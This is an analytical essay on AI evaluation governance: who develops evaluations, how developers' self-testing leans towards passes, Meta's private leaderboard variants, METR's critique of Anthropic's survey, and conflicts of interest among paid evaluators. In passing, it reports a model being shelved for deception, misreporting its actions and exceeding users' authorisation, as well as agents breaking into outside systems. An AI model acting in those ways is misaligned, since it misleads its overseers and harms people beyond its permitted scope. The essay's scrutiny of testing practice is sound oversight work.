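The Oxford memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* offers a method for one part of this problem and compares four ways to develop an evaluation.

| Who develops it | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Secure and independent, with access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to help outside evaluators grow |
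| An institute with contracted experts | Adds specialist knowledge and keeps oversight easy | Expensive, and takes effort to coordinate |
| Third parties with grants | Room for experiments and replication | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI developer | Expert and cost-effective | Conflict of interest and less oversight |

The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing between candidate evaluators, but its two lists contain only eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and how well the candidates' incentives fit with preventing the harm. The other four concern the testing method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it demands, and how easily someone else could verify the result.

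The first step is to find the candidates who can do the work. For instance, an organisation without the necessary security clearance can't build a test from classified information. The second step is to choose the most suitable of these candidates, based on who would work fastest and who is independent enough given the stakes. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, the choice also depends on whether a public body would notice a faulty evaluation, and how soon.

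The memo's biological examples show that one risk may need several kinds of developer. One evaluation would test whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon. Evaluators would probe the model's inner workings and try hard to draw out its abilities. The work could require classified information and extensive access, which rules out most private candidates. Independence is also very important because the harm could be enormous. The memo concludes that government institutes should develop this test themselves.

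Another evaluation, an uplift study, would test whether a model helps people use biological information that is already public. This requires biologists and volunteers but probably no classified information, and for most models no special access. Many more organisations can therefore run one. A model might also help in many ways, all uncertain. The memo recommends paying several third parties to develop such studies and perhaps requiring developers to produce some that others can verify.

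This is a sensible way to match a task to an organisation, but it helps less with the earlier decision about which tasks to fund. According to the memo, ranking risks would require more research on their scale. The memo does not specify who would apply the method across countries, and a government institute that did so might be biased towards judging itself suitable. People from Apollo, SecureBio and UK AISI helped write the memo, so some of the likely recipients of the work helped set the criteria. Their practical experience is valuable, but a funder should probably get a second opinion.

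One of the memo's smaller suggestions might do more to reduce duplication. Governments could require developers to register certain safety evaluations before running them and to report on the evaluations they develop, with sensitive details removed. Public bodies would then have a much better idea of what nobody is testing.

### What existing coordination achieves

The Frontier Model Forum coordinates developers in two main ways. First, its guidance divides outside assessment by purpose. Confirmation checks the developer's own work, robustness testing applies different methods to the same safety claims, and supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A developer that uses these categories is less likely to pay for a repeat of its own test when it wanted a fresh approach. Second, the guidance suggests telling attack testers about known vulnerabilities so that they don't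 spend time rediscovering them. Both measures can reduce duplication within one developer's programme, but they do not prevent different developers from commissioning similar programmes. The Forum itself lists coordination and sustainable funding among the things still to be developed.

The Forum's members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects: weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. A warning from one company could lead another to test for the same problem sooner. But the list does not mention planned tests or tests that found nothing, which evaluators would need to know about to avoid repeating them. The agreement is voluntary and so far covers member companies, not outside evaluators.

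Government institutes have gone further by running three joint testing exercises through their international network. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Working together makes sense here because few institutes have staff who can judge answers in both Korean and Swahili.

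UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise, in July 2025, in more detail. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, six countries translated the material and judged the answers in their own languages, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English judgements. No single institute could easily have done all of this work.

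In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office deliberately ran the same two public benchmarks on the same two open models to make sure that their set-ups were consistent. Each then changed different settings, such as how random the model's answers were or how many attempts it got. One model did worse as randomness increased while the other barely changed, so two institutes could have got different results for the first model just because they used different settings. The analysis also revealed software faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

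These exercises improved testing methods more than they filled gaps in coverage. The organisers deliberately paid little attention to the scores, kept the models anonymous and used mostly public tasks. Better methods make it easier for one institute to rely on another's result, which it must be able to do before it can skip a duplicate test. But none of the network's published accounts describes an institute dropping a test because another had already done it.

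The network has not settled how to choose priorities either. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed this as an open question in February 2026. By July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute INESIA had published advice for evaluators with limited resources. It recommends that they first establish which decision the work will inform and what result would change it, then run light tests to see whether a deeper investigation is worthwhile. This is good advice for a single evaluator, but ten evaluators who follow it separately may all pick the same urgent decision.

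### When a repeated test is worth its cost

Some duplication is valuable. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication can expose mistakes in running a test, biased scoring and results that change with small differences in wording. It recommends replicating mainly those results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. A model that scores just below a warning line is a good candidate for another test, while one that scores far below it usually isn't, unless there is reason to think the first team drew out its abilities poorly.

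Repeating a test is also especially useful after an alarm. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that a testing team detects it half the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. After one alarm, the chance that the model has the ability is about 53%. If a second independent team also reports it, the chance rises to about 92%. After one all-clear, the chance is about 5.5%, and a second all-clear lowers it only to about 3%.

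A developer that controls which tests are repeated could recheck every alarming result and none of the reassuring ones. This would correct errors that made the model look dangerous while leaving in place those that made it look safe. An outside evaluator should therefore be able to choose some of the reassuring results to retest, perhaps at random.

Cutting duplication would probably save less than it first appears, because the tests that are easiest to duplicate are automated and take days, whereas the missing studies with human volunteers are slow and expensive. Cancelling a few repeat runs of a virology exam would not pay for a laboratory trial. But it could free two scarcer resources, the time experts spend re-marking the exam and the few days a team has with an unreleased model, to study risks that nobody has tested.

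## What pushes developers' own tests towards a pass, and what pushes back

Developers' own staff run about 68% of the evaluations in system cards, and they can lean towards a pass even if they are honest and careful. Testing involves many judgement calls, and in most of them the choice that favours release also uses fewer resources.

### The choices a developer controls

A developer first decides which dangers count. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) prioritizes a dangerous capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written separately to satisfy Californian and European rules, does cover harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work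 better than testing before it. This view is reasonable, since it is hard to predict from a laboratory test how an influence campaign would play out. It also means OpenAI has no settled threshold for persuasion that could delay a release.

The developer then decides how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities. For a team hoping to release the model, another week of elicitation costs money, and anything it finds is likely to count against release.

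The developer also sets the threshold. OpenAI fixes its warning scores in advance, so no one can change them after seeing the result. But a company knows roughly how quickly its models are improving and can guess which thresholds the next one will cross. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that the framework has almost nothing on which tests OpenAI will run. Readers have to find that out from the system cards.

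Ambiguous results leave more room for judgement. Under the governance framework, a low score on some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it. This is technically sound, because a model can do well on an exam and still be useless to an attacker. But it also gives developers a defensible reason to recheck only the alarming results. OpenAI makes its final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, which lets it correct for a bad test but makes the decision hard for outsiders to check.

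Finally, the developer chooses what to report. It can describe one version of a test and leave out others, or give a score without the settings that produced it. It also decides whether to include the views of outside experts, whom it often pays.

### How the same model can pass or fail

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks, and its policy requires stricter safeguards if the model solves at least 50%. The model would solve 60% with full elicitation (custom tools and weeks of work on prompts) but only 40% with light elicitation (standard tools and one attempt per task). The developer runs only the light version, truthfully reports 40%, and releases the model without the stricter safeguards.

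A small change in settings could produce a gap this large. If the model had a 40% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and its attempts were independent, a second attempt would raise its success rate to

1 − 0.6² = 64%

The real gain would be smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks. But allowing several attempts instead of one could still change the test's result.

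Error bars would not reveal the problem. For 40 successes in 100 tasks, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 9.6 percentage points

The range is therefore about 30.4% to 49.6%, entirely below the threshold. This doesn't rule out a fail, because the margin covers only chance in the sampling of 100 tasks. It would be just as narrow if nobody had tried to elicit the model's abilities properly.

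A second developer's model might really reach only 40% after every reasonable effort. Both developers' system cards could report the same score and margin, and state that the model was below the threshold. Both might also describe the elicitation as "extensive", a word with no agreed meaning. A reader could not repeat the test to tell the two cases apart, because each developer controls access to its pre-release model and to any version without refusals. Testing the released model would help only partly, since its safeguards could lower the score.

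A more useful card would show how the score changed as the developer put more effort into elicitation. Scores of 30%, 38% and 40% after successive rounds would suggest that the model was near its limit, whereas 20%, 30% and 40% would suggest that more effort could raise the score further. It would also help to have a safety margin, such as applying stricter safeguards from 35% upwards, so that even light elicitation would trigger them. OpenAI says it includes "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size.

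Even with thorough elicitation, a model can pass because the threshold is too high. A developer that found the full 60% but had set its threshold at 65% would also report a pass.

### Competition and OpenAI's clause

Competition discourages caution, because a developer that spends an extra month on testing bears the whole cost of the delay while the public gets most of the benefit. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the 2025 revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation can speed up exam-style tests without lowering their quality, but it is less likely to replace weeks of expert probing.

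The revision also said that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI promised to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterwards.

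The clause has some merit, because if anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, holding back an equally capable one prevents little additional harm and sends customers to the less careful company. However, OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. If other developers copied the clause, they could also keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose three companies have safeguards that rate 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. The first two could each drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third, even though their own models were no safer than before.

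The clause probably still stands. The governance framework doesn't contain it, but in that document OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains in use. When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September 2026, it linked to the April 2025 text as its current framework. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was working on a replacement, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by late November.

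Competition may do more damage through the choices described earlier than through this clause, because OpenAI has to announce a formal adjustment, but a team can cut elicitation short to meet a release date without telling anyone.

### Meta's 27 private variants

The clearest documented example of selective reporting comes from a leaderboard of general ability, where developers want high scores. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, plus another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard. Companies could see their private variants' scores and didn't have to publish them.

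Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when every variant is equally good. Each score contains some error because the number of votes is limited. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of two scores is about 0.6σ too high on average, the best of ten about 1.5σ, and the best of 27 about 2σ.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation (σ) of about 10. With that much error, choosing the best of 27 identical copies would add roughly 20 points.

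Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. Arena's stronger objection was that the gain is small, about 11 points by its estimate after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also said that any developer could test several variants, and that finding the best one is useful to everyone. The researchers' simulation does not settle the dispute, because they describe the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, and Arena says the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores.

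Some of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The team also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how much Meta gained.

Another problem with Llama 4 was easier to establish. The version that Meta entered on the leaderboard was customised to please human voters. The site's operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the published results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder reported him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

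The leaderboard's rules then changed. By September 2025, its operator, then called LMArena (2025), was marking scores as preliminary for any model it had tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes came in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated 30 April, added that developers who want a score to appear before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it turns out to be different.

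These changes help because new votes reduce the luck in a score and the written confirmation makes substituting another model riskier. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still allows developers to test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time.

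In a risk evaluation, the equivalent would be to test several checkpoints or settings and report the lowest score. In the Llama 4 case, a leading developer made heavy use of private testing when the rules allowed it, but this isn't evidence that Meta or anyone else has done the same with a safety test. It would also be much harder to discover with a safety test. Singh and colleagues found the variants by collecting data from a public website, whereas a developer's internal tests leave no public record.

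### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic let METR examine one of its internal judgements in unusual detail. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule much out and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

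METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on much unpublished material. METR saw the survey questions, Anthropic's internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. Anthropic also gave METR examples of the model's mistakes, but only summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff. METR still had the text of five passages that Anthropic had redacted from an earlier report, and answers to more than two dozen questions about that earlier report.

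The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR objected that the answers were therefore compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%. It recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting employees write in a percentage.

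Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but noted that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so if any of the other 11 had given a reassuring answer because they misunderstood the question, nobody would have corrected them.

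METR also criticised the survey's wording. The title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level that the answers would help to rule in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought even a neutral survey would have been weak evidence, because METR's own trials had shown that software developers misjudge how much AI affects their work.

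Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that a model could carry out all the engineering and experiments while humans still set the direction, and that this alone might greatly accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, without showing that automation would become dangerous in AI research before other fields.

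METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. The model was already on sale, so the review could not have influenced the original decision to release it.

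METR produced two versions of its review and recommends the original, which assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it. The original includes a significant objection to Anthropic's statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five participants Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one missing answer. The original also includes a smaller complaint that Anthropic slightly overstated how reassuring the survey was by leaving out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. The updated version drops both points because METR expected Anthropic to correct them, but it keeps the criticisms of the survey's design and of the reasoning.

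One miscounted answer among 16 did not change METR's conclusion. It is more worrying that a developer rested its central claim on a survey that couldn't support it, apparently without intending to mislead. Anthropic deserves some credit for making this visible, since it supplied the questions and let METR publish criticism it could have vetoed.

### Why a developer might report bad news

Developers also have reasons to be strict. A company that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits, regulators and angry customers, and records of a rushed test would hurt its defense in court. The pressure on OpenAI grew in 2026 after its agents broke into outside systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight.

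Liability doesn't always favour thorough testing, though. A written warning may later prove that the company knew about a danger, so a cautious lawyer might prefer a vague report. Damages from a catastrophe could also exceed what the company could pay, which weakens the deterrent where the harm would be greatest.

Concern for their reputation restrains developers most when outsiders can discover the truth. Meta's customised entry attracted criticism almost immediately because people could compare it with the version they downloaded. If a developer makes only a light effort to elicit a model's dangerous capabilities, outsiders may never find out, particularly if no one misuses the model. A dangerous result can hurt business, but it can also help, because customers can see from a high cybersecurity rating that the model is very capable.

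A precautionary classification partly solves the elicitation problem by shifting the burden of proof. The developer applies stricter safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. In the earlier example, a score of 40% would trigger them if the developer thought further work might raise the score to 50%.

OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had taken similar precautions in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. OpenAI also paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger runs for longer,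 while Constantin put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. The delays and extra computing make it hard to dismiss the announcement as publicity, but the developer still decides when it is unsure enough to act.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September 2026, it shelved the release planned for October because of its own test results. According to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

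The model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent persistent while keeping it within its limits. OpenAI therefore gave up a model that was better at completing work, one day before its annual developer conference. This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release at a leading company.

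OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence about what normally happens. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and reported that the model had done worse on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether earlier models had to meet the same standard. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny at the time. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and planned to reuse the new version's underlying model, so it lost less than it would have by abandoning a whole generation. Customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. Commercial interest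 may instead favour releasing a model that follows every instruction but could also help someone make a weapon.

Counting shelved models would not settle the question either. Suppose two developers each test 100 models and shelve five. Their public records would look identical even if one had five unsafe models and caught them all, while the other had ten and missed half.

Results close to a threshold would be more informative. If developers tend to stop eliciting once they have a reassuring result, scores should cluster just below the thresholds. GPT-6 Astra's biology results don't obviously fit this pattern, as most of its scores for the High level were above the threshold. But OpenAI had been taking precautions in biology since 2025, so another High rating probably added little burden. A Critical rating would have added much more, and all the scores for that level were below the threshold.

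## Who pays the evaluators and what that does to their findings

Outside evaluators don't sell models, so they have no launch to lose if a result is alarming. But they need money, computing power and access to unreleased models, and developers can provide all three. An evaluator that relies on a developer for any of these has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

### Where the money comes from

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the evaluator. In November 2025, OpenAI said that it offered all its outside assessors a fee, free use of its models, or both, and that some declined the offer. It also said that no payment ever depended on the results. Four months earlier, OpenAI's answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) had mentioned paying private consultants only "in some instances", with the same assurance about results.

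OpenAI did not say how much it pays its evaluators, and they may not be free to say either. The sample contract terms it published treat "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential, so an evaluator would probably need OpenAI's permission to reveal its fee. Without knowing whether the fee was $10,000 or $1 million, readers can't judge how much the evaluator had to lose.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, who will work inside Anthropic. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it would fund the work directly because it was urgent, and that money for evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

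Some for-profit evaluators have built their whole business on developers' fees. Vals AI, a start-up founded in 2024, tests models on tasks in law, finance and programming, and covers cybersecurity and biosecurity. CNBC reported in October 2026 that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 that year and had announced a $40 million funding round in August. Inc. Russia reported that its revenue was eight times the 2025 level and that model developers pay for the tests. In Cadena 3's *Vals, respaldada por Andreessen Horowitz, busca ser el estándar*, co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to students paying the College Board to take the SAT, the American university entrance exam. But the College Board has far more customers. Well over a million students take the SAT each year, so it gains nothing by flattering one of them, while only a handful of companies build frontier models.

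LMArena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with, and said use of its paid service was running at more than $30 million a year within four months of launch.

Investors in evaluation companies such as Vals and LMArena want growth, and much of it has to come from the developers being tested. Some of these investors also own shares in those developers. Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in xAI in 2024, led the Vals round and took part in LMArena's. Lightspeed, another LMArena investor, led a large funding round for Anthropic in March 2025. I know of no evidence that either firm has tried to influence a score, but both could gain much more from a rise in a developer's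 value than from an evaluator's profits.

Governments fund their own institutes and support private evaluators. METR advises the European AI Office for a fee and receives donations from UK AISI. Public money makes an evaluator less dependent on developers, though a government that wants those developers to invest in its country may not welcome an embarrassing report about them.

Philanthropy pays for most of the nonprofit work. For example, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, received commitments from several large funders in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. A large donation can protect them from this dependence, as METR's finances show.

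### What METR accepts and what it refuses

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. CNBC reported that METR also took no payment from OpenAI for its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Why donate?* says METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This is stricter than the policy Barnes described in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, which would allow such donations if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding.

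METR has enough funding to be strict. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that the organization had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but the growth is still large. CNBC also noted that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, which works out at more than $1.4 million in new commitments per person. Staff now seem harder to find than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has struggled to hire enough researchers.

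METR could therefore do without the free tokens (units of model use) that it gets from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at least when testing models on public sale. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused. METR's website lists 15 model evaluation reports, of which 12 were partnerships with developers. METR produced the other three without a company's involvement, and all three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

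This kind of dependence has affected METR's decisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the need for strong working relationships with companies influenced the project's design, including the offer of a "silent exit option" to participants, and led METR to challenge relatively few of the companies' redactions. METR deserves credit for this disclosure, which is some of the best direct evidence that an evaluator can hold back even when it receives no fee.

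### The repeat-business problem

OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results removes only the most direct incentive to report favorable findings. A developer could still pay in full for a critical report and then hire a different evaluator next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?"

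Suppose an evaluator is considering whether to soften a report. This needn't involve a false statement. The evaluator could drop a worrying example, describe a result as preliminary or decide not to ask for a follow-up test. Softening pays when

Δp × V > q × L

where Δp is the increase in the chance that the developer renews the contract, V is the value of the future work, q is the chance that someone exposes the softening, and L is the loss that exposure would bring. The following figures are purely illustrative.

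| Situation | Expected gain (Δp × V) | Expected loss (q × L) | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable future work | 0.3 × $5m = $1.5m | 0.1 × $10m = $1m | Yes |
| Little future work | 0.3 × $0.5m = $0.15m | 0.1 × $10m = $1m | No |
| Valuable work, more chance of exposure | 0.3 × $5m = $1.5m | 0.2 × $10m = $2m | No |
| Valuable work, little reputation to lose | 0.3 × $5m = $1.5m | 0.1 × $1m = $0.1m | Yes |

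With the figures in the first row, softening findings becomes profitable once the future work is worth more than about $3.3 million. In the third row, doubling the chance of exposure is enough to make softening unprofitable, which shows the value of a second evaluator who can repeat the test. The fourth row suggests that new evaluators may be more vulnerable to this incentive than established ones because they have less reputation to lose.

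Evaluators can value future work for reasons other than money. For METR, this value, V, would include the chance to study the next unreleased model. Refusing fees therefore helps only partly, because V still includes access to models.

A business with many customers can more easily resist pressure from any one of them, because each matters less and a scandal over one report could drive away the rest. Evaluators of frontier models can't easily protect themselves this way, because even one that worked for every leading developer would have only a few clients, and losing any of them would hurt.

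Developers could also end up with mostly lenient evaluators even if nobody softened a report. Suppose a developer hires five strict evaluators and five lenient ones, all of whom honestly believe in their own standards. Each year, it renews 90% of its contracts with the lenient evaluators and 60% of those with the strict ones. After three years, it can expect to have kept 3.6 lenient evaluators and 1.1 strict ones, so about 77% of those remaining would be lenient. Investigating each evaluator's honesty would not reveal a problem, because none of them has changed their standards.

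It isn't certain that developers reward leniency. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements for further assessments with METR, Apollo, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November 2026. By then METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in and, in October, had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI evidently did not cut METR off for this. But OpenAI had publicly promised to bring in outside evaluators, and dropping the best-known one would have looked terrible. A less prominent evaluator might not have been as protected.

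### Shares, jobs and second contracts

An evaluator may also have a personal stake in a developer. Barnes says she sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she also signed a non-disparagement agreement, although she understands from later legal advice that it is unlikely to be enforceable.

A small shareholding gives its owner little reason to distort any single report. If someone holds $1 million in shares and a favourable report raises the price by 0.1%, they gain $1,000. The bigger risk is probably that someone with most of their savings in a company starts to see its critics as unfair.

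Organisations can hold shares too. Epoch AI's *Funders* reports that the nonprofit, which tracks AI progress and builds tests, invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch expects these investments to do well if AI advances quickly, which is when it expects its research to matter most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means Epoch's reserves grow with the value of the industry it measures.

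Career ties to developers are harder to avoid than shareholdings. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered company staff. METR's conflict-of-interest policy balances an evaluator's skills against their possible bias. Excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would rule out many of the people best able to notice when a developer's account is implausible.

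Evaluators' past jobs may matter less than their hope of future ones, since developers can usually pay far more than nonprofits can. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they had assessed would reduce the temptation to please it, but would also make recruitment harder in a field already short of people.

A developer may also buy other services from its evaluator. NPR reported that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and that neither company's press release about the evaluations addressed the possible conflict. If this business is worth much more than the evaluation contract, V in the earlier formula should include the value of both. Accenture might then have a strong reason to please Anthropic even if the evaluation made no profit.

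Evaluators that also sell training data to the developers they test create a subtler problem. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on its own leaderboard. Such a company might design tests that suit its customers' models. It could also favour them by accident, because a model trained on its experts' answers will tend to write the way those experts like.

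Bansal and Maini tested the accidental version with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standing in for the experts at two rival data companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two trained models' answers to about 800 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, and Claude preferred the one trained on its own answers 61% of the time. On a rating scale like the one used for chess players, the Claude-trained model was 7 points behind when GPT-4o judged and 81 points ahead when Claude did.

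This shows that the choice of judge can change a ranking even when nobody cheats. But the experiment used two AI models from 2024 in place of human experts, and it can't show which judge was more accurate. Bansal and Maini also say they did not see this effect in Scale AI's real rankings. One of them works at DatologyAI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

### OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire

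The largest possible reward for an evaluator is a buyout. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable as a separate company.

If the report is right, ordinary fees are tiny compared with what a sale could bring. If a friendly assessment raised the chance of an eventual $5 billion sale by one percentage point, it would be worth $50 million to Goodfire's owners, ten times the value of all the future work in the first row of the table. The figure is again only an illustration, and the reported refusal is decent evidence that the owners did not simply want to sell. But owners sometimes change their minds, particularly if they are offered more.

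The terms of Goodfire's assessment make the conflict somewhat less worrying. The assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to monitor and debug training, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI has good reason to want accurate advice from a contractor. The conflict would matter more if the public or a regulator relied on Goodfire to decide whether a model was safe.

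### FrontierMath and late disclosure

Readers learned too late that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark's development around 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%.

Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role, and the dispute became public in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and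 that Epoch was withholding some problems as a check.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The publicly released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different set of problems. The larger problem was that readers in December could not have known that the company announcing the record had paid for the benchmark and seen many of the answers. Had they known, some would still have trusted the result, while others would have waited for Epoch to repeat it.

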